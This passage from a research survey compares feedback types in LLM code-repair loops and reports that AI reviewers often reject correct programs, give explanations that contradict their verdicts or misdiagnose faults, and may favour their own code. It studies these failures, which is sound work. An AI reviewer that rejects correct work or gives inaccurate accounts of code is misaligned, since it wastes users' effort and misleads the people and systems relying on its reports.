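*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test on code. It used 572 Python tasks: 164 short problems from HumanEval, 230 functions from real projects in CoderEval, and 178 SWE-bench Verified issues that developers had fixed within a single function. For each task, each model received one faulty program and one of six messages, and had one chance to repair the program. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4 and Qwen2.5, all now old. The table gives the average across the five.

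| Message | Origin | Programs repaired |
|---|---|---|
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | Fixed text | 53.1% |
| Warnings about syntax, style and likely bugs | Static analysis tool | 49.2% |
| Failing tests and expected outputs | Test run | 57.9% |
| Advice written without the correct solution | GPT-4o-mini | 48.8% |
| Advice written with the correct solution | GPT-4o-mini | 62.9% |
| Fixed text, warnings, test results and solution-based advice | Combined | 63.6% |

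The advice written without the solution is closest to what a reviewer agent provides, and it did worse than the fixed text for all five models, by 2.9 to 5.1 points. In one case, GPT-4o-mini's suggestions about encryption keys led the generator to add error handling but leave the fault, an extra argument in a function call, in place. When GPT-4o-mini was given the correct solution, its advice did better than the fixed text by almost 10 points. The same small model wrote both kinds of advice, so the large difference comes from whether it had the solution.

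A stronger reviewer with tools for running the code might do much better than GPT-4o-mini did unaided. The result shows that poor advice can be worse than a bare verdict, but it does not establish how often a current reviewer gives poor advice. Every program in the experiment was also faulty, so Dai and colleagues could not measure how often each message would lead a model to break correct code.

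Additional rounds did not close the gaps. In a separate three-round experiment on the SWE-bench tasks, test results outperformed the fixed text by 5.6 points after the first round and 7.4 after the third, averaged over the five models. Solution-based advice outperformed it by 15.8 points after the first round and 18.2 after the third. Small differences may not be reliable, however, because advice written without the solution tied with the fixed text on these tasks in the single-round experiment but trailed it by 5.2 points in the first round of the three-round one.

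Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated the single-round test on an earlier version of the benchmark, which had 394 tasks and no SWE-bench issues. GPT-4o's repair rate was 50.2% with model-written advice, 57.5% with the fixed text and 60.4% with test results. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 56.0%, 62.5% and 66.6%. The advice again came from a model without access to the solution and again did worse than a bare verdict.

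Lalonde and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini plant 100 faults in Java programs, 50 logic errors and 50 compilation errors. The same model wrote the advice and made the repairs. It repaired 43 of the 50 logic errors with the fixed text, 41 with test results and 37 with advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The test messages may have contained too little to help, because the converted tests checked only whether a condition was true, and a failure without a custom message gave little beyond the verdict. The model repaired 47 of the 50 compilation errors with the compiler's message, 46 with the fixed text and 39 with advice. The advice was significantly worse than either alternative on these errors.

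In *ConvCodeWorld*, Han, Hwang and colleagues (2025) studied longer exchanges, with up to ten rounds of feedback on 1,140 Python problems. They started with compiler messages and added results from some or all of the tests, comments by GPT-4o, or both. "Novice" comments mostly restated the other feedback in words, while GPT-4o wrote "expert" comments after seeing the correct code. GPT-4 solved 46.0% of the problems at first, 60.3% with results from some tests and 70.5% with results from all of them. With expert comments and no test results, it solved 89.7%.

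Even a novice comment could help a weaker generator. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B rose from 35.2% to 37.5% when it received all the test results, and to 48.2% when it also received a novice comment. Adding the comment raised GPT-4's score by only 2 points. An explanation can help by making an existing error message easier to use, but this benefit appears to shrink as the generator improves.

*ConvCodeWorld* has no condition in which the generator learns only that its program is wrong, so the gains it reports combine the effects of the verdict, the extra rounds and the content of the message. Compiler messages alone left GPT-4's score at 46.0%, because the compiler reports no errors when a program compiles. In *FeedbackEval*, the test results used as feedback come from the same tests that score the repair, and a system working on a new bug would not have those tests. *Experimental Settings in LLM-Based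 Program Repair* (2026) recommends that every repair study report how detailed its feedback was, how many rounds it allowed and whether the feedback came from public or hidden tests.

### The amount and type of detail

Experiments show that feedback with too little or too much detail can lead to fewer correct fixes. The repair system *CausalRepair* (2026) gives its generator only the lines of the failing test that affect the failure. Replacing these with just the failing line and the error message cut the number of correct fixes by 38.3%, and supplying the whole test function cut it by 10.0%.

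*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) tests five levels of hint on 400 compilation failures. A model wrote the hints from the correct fix but left out all file names, variable names, line numbers and code. A summary of about 180 words worked best, raising pass@1 from 44.5% without a hint to 53.5%, and longer hints did worse. In *ConvCodeWorld*, the open-weight model Qwen1.5-32B solved 75.9% of the problems with expert comments alone but only 57.1% when it also received all the test results. Han and colleagues suggest that weaker models struggle to use complex feedback.

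Different types of detail can also complement each other. *FLARE* (2026) combines test output with a diagnosis of which parts of the code to revise. When GPT-4o-mini generated one candidate for each BigCodeBench problem, pass@1 was 53.8% with test output alone, 50.4% with the diagnosis alone and 58.5% with both. With ten candidates, the figures were 59.5%, 58.4% and 69.7%, so the gain from adding the diagnosis to the test output grew from 4.7 to 10.2 points. More attempts therefore do not always make detailed feedback redundant, particularly when many problems remain unsolved.

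### Faults that the checker does not detect

Feedback cannot help if the checker accepts a faulty program. This happened when Ray and Goyal tried their method on 15 HumanEval tasks, with one visible test for each. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, so the loop ended before any feedback was given. One of the 15 programs failed the hidden tests, so every feedback condition scored 14 out of 15.

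Coding agents that write or choose their own tests face the same limit on real repositories. *To Run or Not to Run* (2026) examined issues that agents had failed to resolve and found that, in 81.2% of cases for Claude Code and all cases for Codex, the agent's own tests had passed at least once after it edited the code. A reviewer agent could in principle notice a fault that those tests miss, which is a reason to use one even when its explanations are less reliable than a test result.

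Accuracy in the planning experiments also depended heavily on the checker being right. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced VAL with a second GPT-4 call that judged each plan and wrote its own criticism, accuracy fell from 88% to 55%. The GPT-4 verifier had accepted 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. When Stechly and colleagues made the same replacement, GPT-4's final answers were less accurate than its first answers on three of the four tasks, with accuracy in graph colouring falling from 16% to 2%. In a separate check of its verdicts on that task, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, and its criticisms often mentioned links that did not exist. Because the verdict and the message changed together, these comparisons cannot separate the effect of false explanations from that of false verdicts.

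## Experiments on whether asking for an explanation changes the verdict

A test suite's verdict doesn't depend on how much of its output the controller passes on, but a reviewer agent's verdict may change because the same prompt also asks for an explanation. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* by giving models the same code under different instructions.

Jin and Chen used more than 700 short Python tasks from HumanEval, MBPP (a set of basic programming problems) and QuixBugs (small algorithms with known faults). Each task had one correct and one faulty program, so they could measure false rejections and false acceptances on the same tasks. Five models judged each program against the written requirement alone, without running the code.

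### Three prompts for the same code

The first prompt asked only whether the code met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation, and the third for an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected.

| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
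|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o changed the most. When the prompt asked for an explanation, its false acceptances on MBPP fell from 3.7% to zero, but its false rejections doubled. The third prompt prevented about 19 false acceptances and raised false rejections from 184 to 451, or about 14 more for each additional faulty program caught. In a repair loop that starts with 40 correct patches out of 100, GPT-4o would send back about 14 correct patches under the first prompt and 30 under the second if its MBPP rates held, which raises the fix rate the loop needs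 to break even.

The other models do not all follow this pattern. Gemini's verdicts barely changed when the prompt added only a request for an explanation. Mistral rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks, but its false acceptances on HumanEval rose from 6.7% to 14.6%. The third prompt had a more consistent effect. It produced more false rejections than the second on every benchmark for every model except Llama, which already rejected nearly everything. A reviewer agent that suggests changes is closer to this third case than to the second.

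Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. When Jin and Chen reused the third prompt as the baseline for a later experiment, Claude's false-rejection rate on HumanEval rose from 36.0% to 46.0%, and Gemini's fell from 34.1% to 25.0%. Differences of up to ten points between prompts may therefore mean little for these two models. GPT-4o's two sets of results differed by at most 2.5 points, so its increases are much larger than the noise.

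All three prompts put the verdict first, so GPT-4o had not yet written any explanation when it answered yes or no. Its verdicts therefore changed because of the request itself. Jin and Chen call the effect an over-correction bias, in which a request to explain and repair code leads a model to assume that the code has a fault. They also suggest that a longer prompt may imply stricter criteria, such as good style or efficiency. In the third prompt, the model is told to explain and fix the code only if its answer is no. Two of the prompt's three steps describe what to do after a rejection, which may make rejection look like the expected answer. Jin and Chen could not separate these possibilities because they tried only one wording of each prompt.

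Unclear requirements are a weaker objection, because the descriptions were the same under every prompt and ambiguity alone cannot explain a rise from 35.9% to 74.1%. A model may still reject a reference program because it reads an ambiguous description differently, and the experiment would count that as a false rejection.

### Earlier results with older models

In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) found the same effect in a smaller experiment, which used the same three kinds of prompt on correct programs only. GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 22.0% with an explanation, and 11.0% with an explanation and a fix. Gemini 2.0 Flash's acceptance rate fell only from 59.1% to 53.0%. In the later study, from 2026, GPT-4o accepted 73.8% of the same benchmark's correct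 programs under the verdict-only prompt, so false-rejection rates evidently depend on details of the set-up as well as on the request for an explanation.

Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, found that asking for a rationale had almost no effect. Eight older models judged 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions, and the researchers measured agreement between the verdicts and test results using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect. GPT-4-turbo, the best judge, scored 0.16 on Java without a rationale and 0.17 with one, and 0.05 and 0.07 on Python. However, kappa combines false acceptances and false rejections, so the score could stay stable even if one rose and the other fell, as they did for GPT-4o.

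GPT-4-turbo also made a different mix of errors. When prompted to reason step by step before answering, it accepted 50% of the wrong Java functions and rejected 28% of the correct ones. One likely reason for the difference is that these wrong functions were models' own failed attempts, whereas many of Jin and Chen's faulty programs were correct programs with a fault planted in them. When Crupi and colleagues planted faults in functions that the two best judges had accepted, each judge caught at least 88% of them. Jin and Chen's near-zero rate of false acceptances may therefore be too optimistic for a repair loop, where the reviewer sees faults that a generator made while trying to write correct code.

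### Putting the reasoning before the verdict

Jin and Chen's 2025 experiment also included two prompts that, unlike its three main ones, asked the model to reason before deciding. One told the model to list everything the requirement demands and then check the code against each item. The other told it to describe the required behaviour, describe separately what the code does, and compare the two descriptions. Compared with the verdict-only prompt, each raised the acceptance of correct code in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4o's acceptance on HumanEval rose from 52.4% to 72.0% with the checklist and 85.4% with the comparison. But the experiment included no faulty programs, so the higher acceptance could simply mean that the prompts made the models more lenient.

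*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured both kinds of error on digital circuit code written in Verilog, a hardware language. The benchmark has 114 designs, each with a correct and a faulty module, and most of the faults are real mistakes by code-writing models. The standard prompt was to give the verdict and then a short reason. Mahmud separately varied the order of verdict and reason, and whether the prompt included an instruction to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. The table gives false rejections first and false acceptances second.

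| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, then short reason | 58.8% / 1.8% | 53.5% / 2.6% | 38.6% / 3.5% |
| Verdict, then step-by-step trace | 61.4% / 3.5% | 58.8% / 3.5% | 34.2% / 1.8% |
| Short reason, then verdict | 33.3% / 10.5% | 23.7% / 13.2% | 27.2% / 2.6% |
| Step-by-step trace, then verdict | 19.3% / 8.8% | 18.4% / 14.0% | 15.8% / 3.5% |

The position of the reasoning affected accuracy more than its length did. Asking for a trace after the verdict made the outputs about three times as long but did not significantly change accuracy. Moving even a short reason before the verdict raised accuracy by about 8 percentage points on average, and asking for a trace before the verdict raised it by about 13.

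The two GPT models changed partly because they became more lenient, as their false acceptances also rose. Gemma improved without a rise in false acceptances. At these rates, tracing before the verdict reduces GPT-4.1's total errors if more than about 15% of the patches are correct, and GPT-4.1 mini's if more than about 25% are. However, a false acceptance may do more harm than a false rejection, since it ends the loop.

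Mahmud chose these three models because they had gained most from reasoning first in a wider test of 12. Models that already reason at length changed little. Claude Haiku 5.5 classified 97.4% of the modules correctly in either order. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar division outside programming. Most judges became less consistent when they no longer wrote an explanation before their verdicts, but on harder comparisons a few of the strongest held steady or improved slightly.

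### Over-rejection in 2026 models

Under the standard prompt, 11 of Mahmud's 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but the share of correct modules rejected ranged from 1.8% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 58.8% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 5.3% and GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9%. Strong models can therefore avoid most false rejections even when they write the verdict first, at least on single modules of up to 134 lines.

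Larger programs are much harder to review. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had ten current models each review 2,180 implementations of requests in real Python projects. The models could write and run their own tests. Half of the implementations were wrong. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-5.6 rejected 41–58% of the correct implementations. The Claude, GLM and Kimi models instead accepted 77–95% of the wrong ones. The wrong implementations were a difficult sample because a coding agent had submitted each one as finished. Hidden tests decided which implementations counted as correct, so vague specifications may also account for some of the disagreement.

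Neither experiment repeats Jin and Chen's central comparison. Mahmud asked for a reason in every prompt, and Cuadron and Gupta did not vary whether the reviewer had to explain itself. The closest test is in Mahmud's second row, where the prompt required a longer explanation after the verdict. False rejections rose by 2.6 points for GPT-4.1 and 5.3 for GPT-4.1 mini but fell by 4.4 for Gemma. These changes are far smaller than GPT-4o's on MBPP. The 2026 results show that some current models still over-reject, but not that asking for an explanation still causes it.

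### The reasons behind false rejections

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons models gave for 4,190 false rejections. In 48.2% of them, the model claimed a logic error, often without naming an input that would expose it. The model invented a requirement in 14.1%, claimed a boundary error, such as `<` in place of `≤`, in 13.2%, and misread the description in 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so telling a reviewer to ignore them would prevent few false rejections.

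Crupi and colleagues read a smaller sample by hand and found more basic errors. In 33% of the false rejections, the model criticised statements that were not in the function or reported something as missing that the function already did. In 19%, it misunderstood what a statement does.

Jin and Chen suggest requiring the reviewer to cite the part of the requirement that the code violates and to give a concrete input with the resulting output. If the requirement makes the expected output clear, the controller could run the input and discard the claim if the result doesn't support it. This would filter out some false claims but would not make the reviewer's reasoning more accurate.

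### Explanations that contradict the verdict

Some explanations contradict the verdict they accompany. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported the yes or no before it. On MBPP with the second prompt, GPT-4o marked 141 of Gemini's roughly 1,000 explanations as contradictory or unclear, compared with 10 of its own. Asking for a fix as well made such explanations more common for GPT-4o on every benchmark, but reduced Gemini's count on MBPP to 97.

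A contradiction's effect on a repair loop depends on its direction. In 93% of its 61 contradictions, GPT-4o rejected the code and then described it as correct. A generator would receive an instruction to revise the code along with an explanation of why it is correct. In 88% of its 147 contradictions, Gemini accepted the code and then described a fault. The loop would end at the acceptance, and the controller would never pass on the warning.

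Under the verdict-first prompt, Mahmud found 15 reviews in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In one, Gemma accepted a module and then wrote that it computed XOR, although the specification asked for the opposite function, XNOR. When asked for the reason first, the models judged all 15 modules correctly. An explanation written too late to change the verdict can therefore still be right, and a controller that compares the two could catch some errors that would be missed from the verdict alone.

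### Right verdicts with wrong diagnoses

A reviewer can also reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. When a model correctly rejected a faulty program under the third prompt, GPT-4o compared its explanation with two labels: the symptom, such as incorrect output or a crash, and the bug type, such as missing logic or a wrong value. The explanations matched the symptom in 91–100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the bug type in only 38–75%. The bug-type match rate was highest for missing logic, at 81%, and was a little under half for wrong operators.

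Neither measure shows directly whether an explanation would help a generator. "Incorrect output" describes most faulty programs, so a high match rate for symptoms is easy to reach. An explanation whose bug type does not match the label can still contain good advice. For example, a function that counts the digits of a number had the loop condition `n != 12` where it needed `n != 0`. The explanation identified this condition and gave the correct repair, which was to continue the loop until the number reached 0. It counted as a misdiagnosis because it described the fault as missing logic, while the label was a wrong value.

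The symptom in the same explanation was marked correct, although it was partly wrong. The symptom it gave was that the loop stops too early for 12345, 11223305 and 4123459. If the loop drops the last digit each time, as digit counters usually do, 12345 becomes 12 and the loop stops early, but the other two numbers never become 12, so the loop never ends for them.

Newer models and more direct measures give better results. Mahmud had two models from different companies check all 1,309 correct rejections in the circuit benchmark, and 94% of the rejections named the real defect. The strongest reviewers were almost always right, but Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty modules and named the real defect in only 41%. A person checked every explanation the two models had marked as a false claim but none they had approved, so the 94% may be somewhat too high.

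In *Solver to System*, Berman, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) planted faults in programs that simulate physical processes such as heat flow, and let models run the code before judging it. In 31% of the cases where Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected a program, it identified none of the faults responsible. It often detected the numerical effect of a reversed sign but attributed it to another part of the code. Gemini 3.7 Flash identified at least one corrupted line every time, although 3–5% of its explanations contained a false claim. These figures also come from a model acting as judge.

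Older repair systems can give much worse diagnoses. *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair* (2026) classed as incorrect 223 of the 281 explanations (79.4%) that the repair system MORepair gave for Java faults in the Defects4J collection. MORepair writes patches instead of reviewing them, so the figure is not a reviewer's error rate.

### What a wrong diagnosis does to the next patch

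If a reviewer correctly rejects a patch but blames the wrong line in its explanation, the generator may change working code and leave the fault in place. The next review can then start with two faults instead of one. This may be why the solution-free advice in *FeedbackEval* did worse than a fixed message.

One case from *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of faults that code changes introduced into working software, shows how a wrong diagnosis can lead to a failed patch. The failing test was called `leftInputUnclosed`, which led the model to focus on a line that closed an input. The model deleted the line or made it conditional, and never found the real cause. Wrong diagnoses accounted for 44% of the failures the study analysed. Here the wrong diagnosis was the generator's own, but a reviewer's explanation could mislead it in the same way and with more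 apparent authority.

*Agent That Debugs* (2025) measured how the correctness of patches depends on the diagnosis in VulDebugger, a system that repairs security faults. VulDebugger found the correct cause and location in 33 of 50 projects, and 75.8% of its patches for those projects were correct. The share was lower when the cause or location was wrong. Easier faults are probably easier both to diagnose and to repair, so the diagnosis probably does not explain the whole difference.

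### Checking a rejection with the reviewer's own fix

If a reviewer proposes a fix, the controller can run it instead of relying on the explanation. Jin and Chen built a filter that does this only when the reviewer rejects a program and supplies a corrected version. The filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the requirement, then chooses among four outcomes.

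| Original program | Proposed fix | Interpretation | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra tests | The fix was unnecessary | Accept |
| Passes | Fails | The fix broke working code | Accept |
| Fails | Passes | The fix repaired a real fault | Reject |
| Fails | Fails | The extra tests or the fix may be wrong | Use only the benchmark's tests and review again, up to twice; reject if still unresolved |

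Averaged over the five models, false rejections under the third prompt fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. False acceptances on HumanEval rose from an average of 3.7% to 4.6% because some faulty programs passed the tests. On QuixBugs, where the tests are often shallow, false acceptances rose from 14.5% to 16.5%.

Much of this improvement reverses an increase that the third prompt had caused. With the verdict-only prompt, the same models falsely rejected 34.2% of the correct HumanEval programs on average, which is a fairer baseline than 54.8%. Compared with its verdict-only rates, GPT-4o's false rejections after filtering fell from 26.2% to 23.2% on HumanEval but rose from 35.9% to 40.0% on MBPP. The other four models ended well below their verdict-only rates on both benchmarks.

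The larger limitation is the benchmark's own tests, which the correct programs pass. Running those tests on the original program would have exposed most false rejections without any proposed fix. A reviewer of a new bug report may have no test that covers the fault, and then the filter depends on the extra tests. For example, the first patch for `tail` fails when `n` is 5 and the list has three items. If the reviewer rightly rejects it and proposes `xs[max(0,len(xs)-n):]`, but the tests try only `n` = 0 and `n` = 2, both versions pass with the same outputs, and the filter turns a correct rejection into a false acceptance. One extra test with `n` = 5 and the correct expected output would prevent this.

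## Experiments in which a model reviews its own code

In self-critique, the model that wrote the code also reviews it, without test results or other outside evidence. A repair system can add this step to any task with a few extra model calls, since it needs neither tests nor a second model.

### Early gains and early doubts

Three methods made the idea popular in 2023. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, then repeatedly criticises and rewrites it. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) puts its gains at about 20%. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Reflexion as a method in which the model explains why an attempt failed when run, and these explanations are kept in memory for later attempts. In Self-Debug, a model debugs its own program, with or without running it. The three are often cited together, but a gain that depends on running the code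 does not show that a model can find its own mistakes by rereading the code.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve on reasoning tasks when they had to correct themselves without outside feedback, and that accuracy could even fall, according to Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). Some of the gains reported earlier came from loops that used the correct answers to decide when to revise. Such a loop never revises a right answer, so its break rate (how often revision makes a right answer wrong) is zero.

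### Self-repair and resampling at equal cost

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, asked whether a model should use its calls to repair failed programs or to write new ones from scratch. In both cases the verdict came from the problem's tests rather than the model, so it was reliable. When a program failed, the model received the error message or a failing input, wrote a short explanation of the fault, and then wrote a revised program.

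Olausson and colleagues matched the budgets by number of programs. They compared the success rate of ten initial programs with one repair each, up to 20 programs in total, with that of 20 independent programs from the same model. A problem counted as solved if any of the programs passed. They found the same trends when they counted tokens instead.

On 300 problems from APPS, a collection of programming exercises and competition tasks, GPT-4 did 1.05 times as well with ten first programs and one repair each as with 20 independent programs. With two first programs and ten repairs each, it did 0.97 times as well as with 22 independent programs. GPT-4 gained 8% in its best setting. GPT-3.5 gained slightly on APPS overall, and only when it started from many programs, but its best gain on the competition-level problems was 34%. On HumanEval, Code Llama gained up to 10% and GPT-3.5 up to 3%.

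Spending the budget on more initial programs consistently worked better than spending it on more repairs of each one. Olausson and colleagues suggest that a larger and more varied set is more likely to include a program that is nearly right. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

They then replaced each model's own explanations with those of a stronger model and kept the rest of the loop. At every budget, Code Llama and GPT-3.5 did better with these explanations than with their own, and better than with independent sampling. The result identifies the explanation as the bottleneck. Because the independent samples came from the weaker models, the experiment does not show that using a stronger model to review is better than having it write the program.

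For GPT-4, 16 human participants wrote the replacement explanations, two for each of 40 failing programs. GPT-4 then made 25 repairs from each explanation.

| Problem level | Repairs that passed with GPT-4's explanation | Repairs that passed with a person's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

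The programs, verdicts and repair model were the same in both columns, so the difference comes from the explanations. Only 2 of the participants' 80 explanations contained code or pseudocode, so the participants were not simply supplying the answer. GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the participants. The participants sometimes said that they were unsure, which GPT-4 never did.

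These results are for models from 2023 on short, self-contained programs with complete tests. They don't include a break rate, because programs that passed the tests were never revised.

### Fix and break rates without tests

In *SELF-REDRAFT*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had models review their own code without tests. They compared Self-Refine with their variant, Self-Redraft, in which the model ends each review by recommending whether to accept the program, refine it, or write a new one with a different approach. Six models worked on 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems for up to 16 rounds, and both methods started from the same initial programs.

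| Model | Fix rate, Self-Refine | Fix rate, Self-Redraft | Break rate, Self-Refine | Break rate, Self-Redraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.29% | 5.18% | 1.11% | 1.27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 19.52% | 23.02% | 1.70% | 2.33% |
| Kimi K2 | 9.89% | 12.99% | 1.57% | 2.57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.15% | 6.74% | 1.68% | 3.78% |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 18.68% | 20.33% | 2.69% | 3.01% |
| Qwen3-Next | 26.53% | 29.34% | 0.30% | 0.60% |

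Self-Redraft repaired more wrong programs than Self-Refine for every model, but it also broke more correct ones. On average, it did only 0.615 percentage points better. For Llama 4 Maverick, the option to redraft added 2.59 points to the fix rate and 2.10 to the break rate, so it produces a net gain only if fewer than about 55% of the first programs are correct. For Qwen3-Next, that limit is about 90%.

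The break rates are far lower than the roughly 23% that Xie and colleagues measured for one round of self-critique by Qwen2.5-Coder. The models are newer, and Self-Redraft stops as soon as the model accepts its program, which protects many correct programs from revision. But the model also accepts many wrong programs, which then go unrepaired. GPT-4.1 mini repaired about 3% of its wrong programs in 16 rounds of Self-Refine and 5% with Self-Redraft. Eight independently written programs included a correct one more often than Self-Redraft ended with one, even though Self-Redraft could write up to 17. Using the eight would require a verifier to pick a correct program, which this setting lacks.

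In *ExeCRE*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a method criticises code that is already correct. They tested TextGrad, among other methods, in which a model criticises a program and revises it accordingly, here for 20 rounds. On 182 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5.2 with TextGrad criticised correct code on an average of 113.2 problems over five runs. GPT-5.2's first programs were correct on 62.7% of the problems, or about 114, so it criticised nearly every correct program. The counts for Qwen2.5-Coder (50.4) and Llama 3.1 8B (30.0) also match the number of problems each model solved at the first attempt.

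TextGrad still raised GPT-5.2's pass@1 from 62.7% to 69.9%. A model can respond to needless criticism with a harmless change, so these counts show how often reviews were unnecessary, not how often they led to broken programs.

ConTested, a method that uses tests written by the model as feedback, criticised correct code almost as often, on 104.6 problems, and pass@1 fell to 55.6%. In this experiment the same model wrote and corrected the tests, whereas in the original version of ConTested a stronger model or a person corrected them.

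ExeCRE has the model write ten simple, slow solutions to each problem and runs them on hundreds of random inputs. It estimates each solution's reliability from how their outputs agree. If the most reliable solution scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected results of new tests. Otherwise the loop uses only the problem's public tests. This reduced the number of problems on which correct code was criticized to 14.0 and raised pass@1 to 72.8%. ExeCRE avoided about 99 unnecessary criticisms but scored only 2.9 points higher than TextGrad, which suggests that most of those criticisms had wasted computation without making the final code wrong. Because ExeCRE runs code to get its evidence, it is not self-critique in the strict sense.

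### Where self-critique helps outside code

Stav and colleagues tested five models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. Their clearest case is SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding values that work can be very hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula part by part. The other tasks included BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, and the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, which test expert knowledge. The table converts the published results for Claude Haiku 4.5 into fix and break rates.

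| Task | Right at first | Fix rate | Break rate | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 93.6% |
| BBEH, open answers | 28.8% | 14% | 24% | 31.9% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 35.0% | 20% | 38% | 34.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 12% | 77% | 13.5% |

The model identified its correct answers on the SAT and kept them. On Humanity's Last Exam, it changed most of its correct answers to wrong ones, but accuracy still rose slightly because so few answers had been correct at first. Many of those correct answers were probably guesses, which the model replaced with other guesses.

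Across the tasks in BBEH, self-critique tended to help more when a task was easier to check (rank correlation 0.65) and when it required more reasoning (0.54). Two language models rated the tasks on both properties, so the ratings are rough. Pooled over the five models, self-critique improved results on every benchmark. The early finding that self-correction fails on reasoning therefore no longer holds in general, though the gains outside SAT were uneven.

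The study did not include code, which probably falls between the extremes. A model can trace a program on an example from the requirement, much as it checks a SAT answer. The model has no comparable way to decide whether the program is correct on every input, or whether the model itself has understood the requirement.

### How a review can reinforce an error

When a model reviews its own code, the same misreading of the task can affect both the code and the review. For example, a model may misread the task as requiring `tail` to return an empty list when `n` exceeds the list's length, write a patch that does so, and then approve it.

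Indirect evidence suggests that such misreadings persist from one call to the next. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had models translate problems from English into formal specifications, which a solver then executed. On a set of 500 logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right about 77% of the time. Three independent translations led to different results on only 7 of the problems, so the model was wrong in all three attempts on roughly 100 problems. It is reasonable to infer that a reviewing call would share the error, but the experiment repeated only the translation, not the review, and so did not measure this.

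A false criticism can also do harm, because the generator receives it as an instruction to change working code. In one of Dong and colleagues' cases, the first program passed both the public and the hidden tests but failed tests derived from an unreliable reference solution. In Vaccarino and colleagues' logic problems, self-review found fault with every wrong specification but also with 90.6% of the correct ones, so a rejection was very weak evidence of an error. Across all their logic and planning problems, revision after self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 correct specifications (11.8%), more than it fixed. GPT-4's unhedged explanations in the 2023 experiment may have added to this kind of harm by giving the generator no sign of which advice to ignore, but nobody has tested that.

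The wording of the request can also matter. An open request to improve something does not naturally allow the answer that no change is needed. TextGrad's criticism of nearly every correct program fits this explanation, as does a result from Stav and colleagues on the word game Codenames. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. The other four models improved at the game. On SAT, asking models to revisit their answers did almost no harm to any of them, so an open request is not enough to cause damage where the model can check its work.

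False criticism and needless revision have been measured. But none of these experiments varies one mechanism while holding the others fixed, so it is still conjecture how much of the damage comes from a shared misreading and how much from the prompt.

### Self-preference and reviewers from another family

A model might also be lenient towards its own code because it prefers that kind of code, a bias known as self-preference. A model that chooses its own answers more often does not necessarily have this bias, because those answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares a model's scores for its own answers with independent judgements of their quality, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises the same objection to early measurements. For code, tests can replace the independent judgement. Crupi and colleagues defined a bias coefficient as the average difference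 between a judge's verdicts and the test results, calculated separately for each model whose code it judged.

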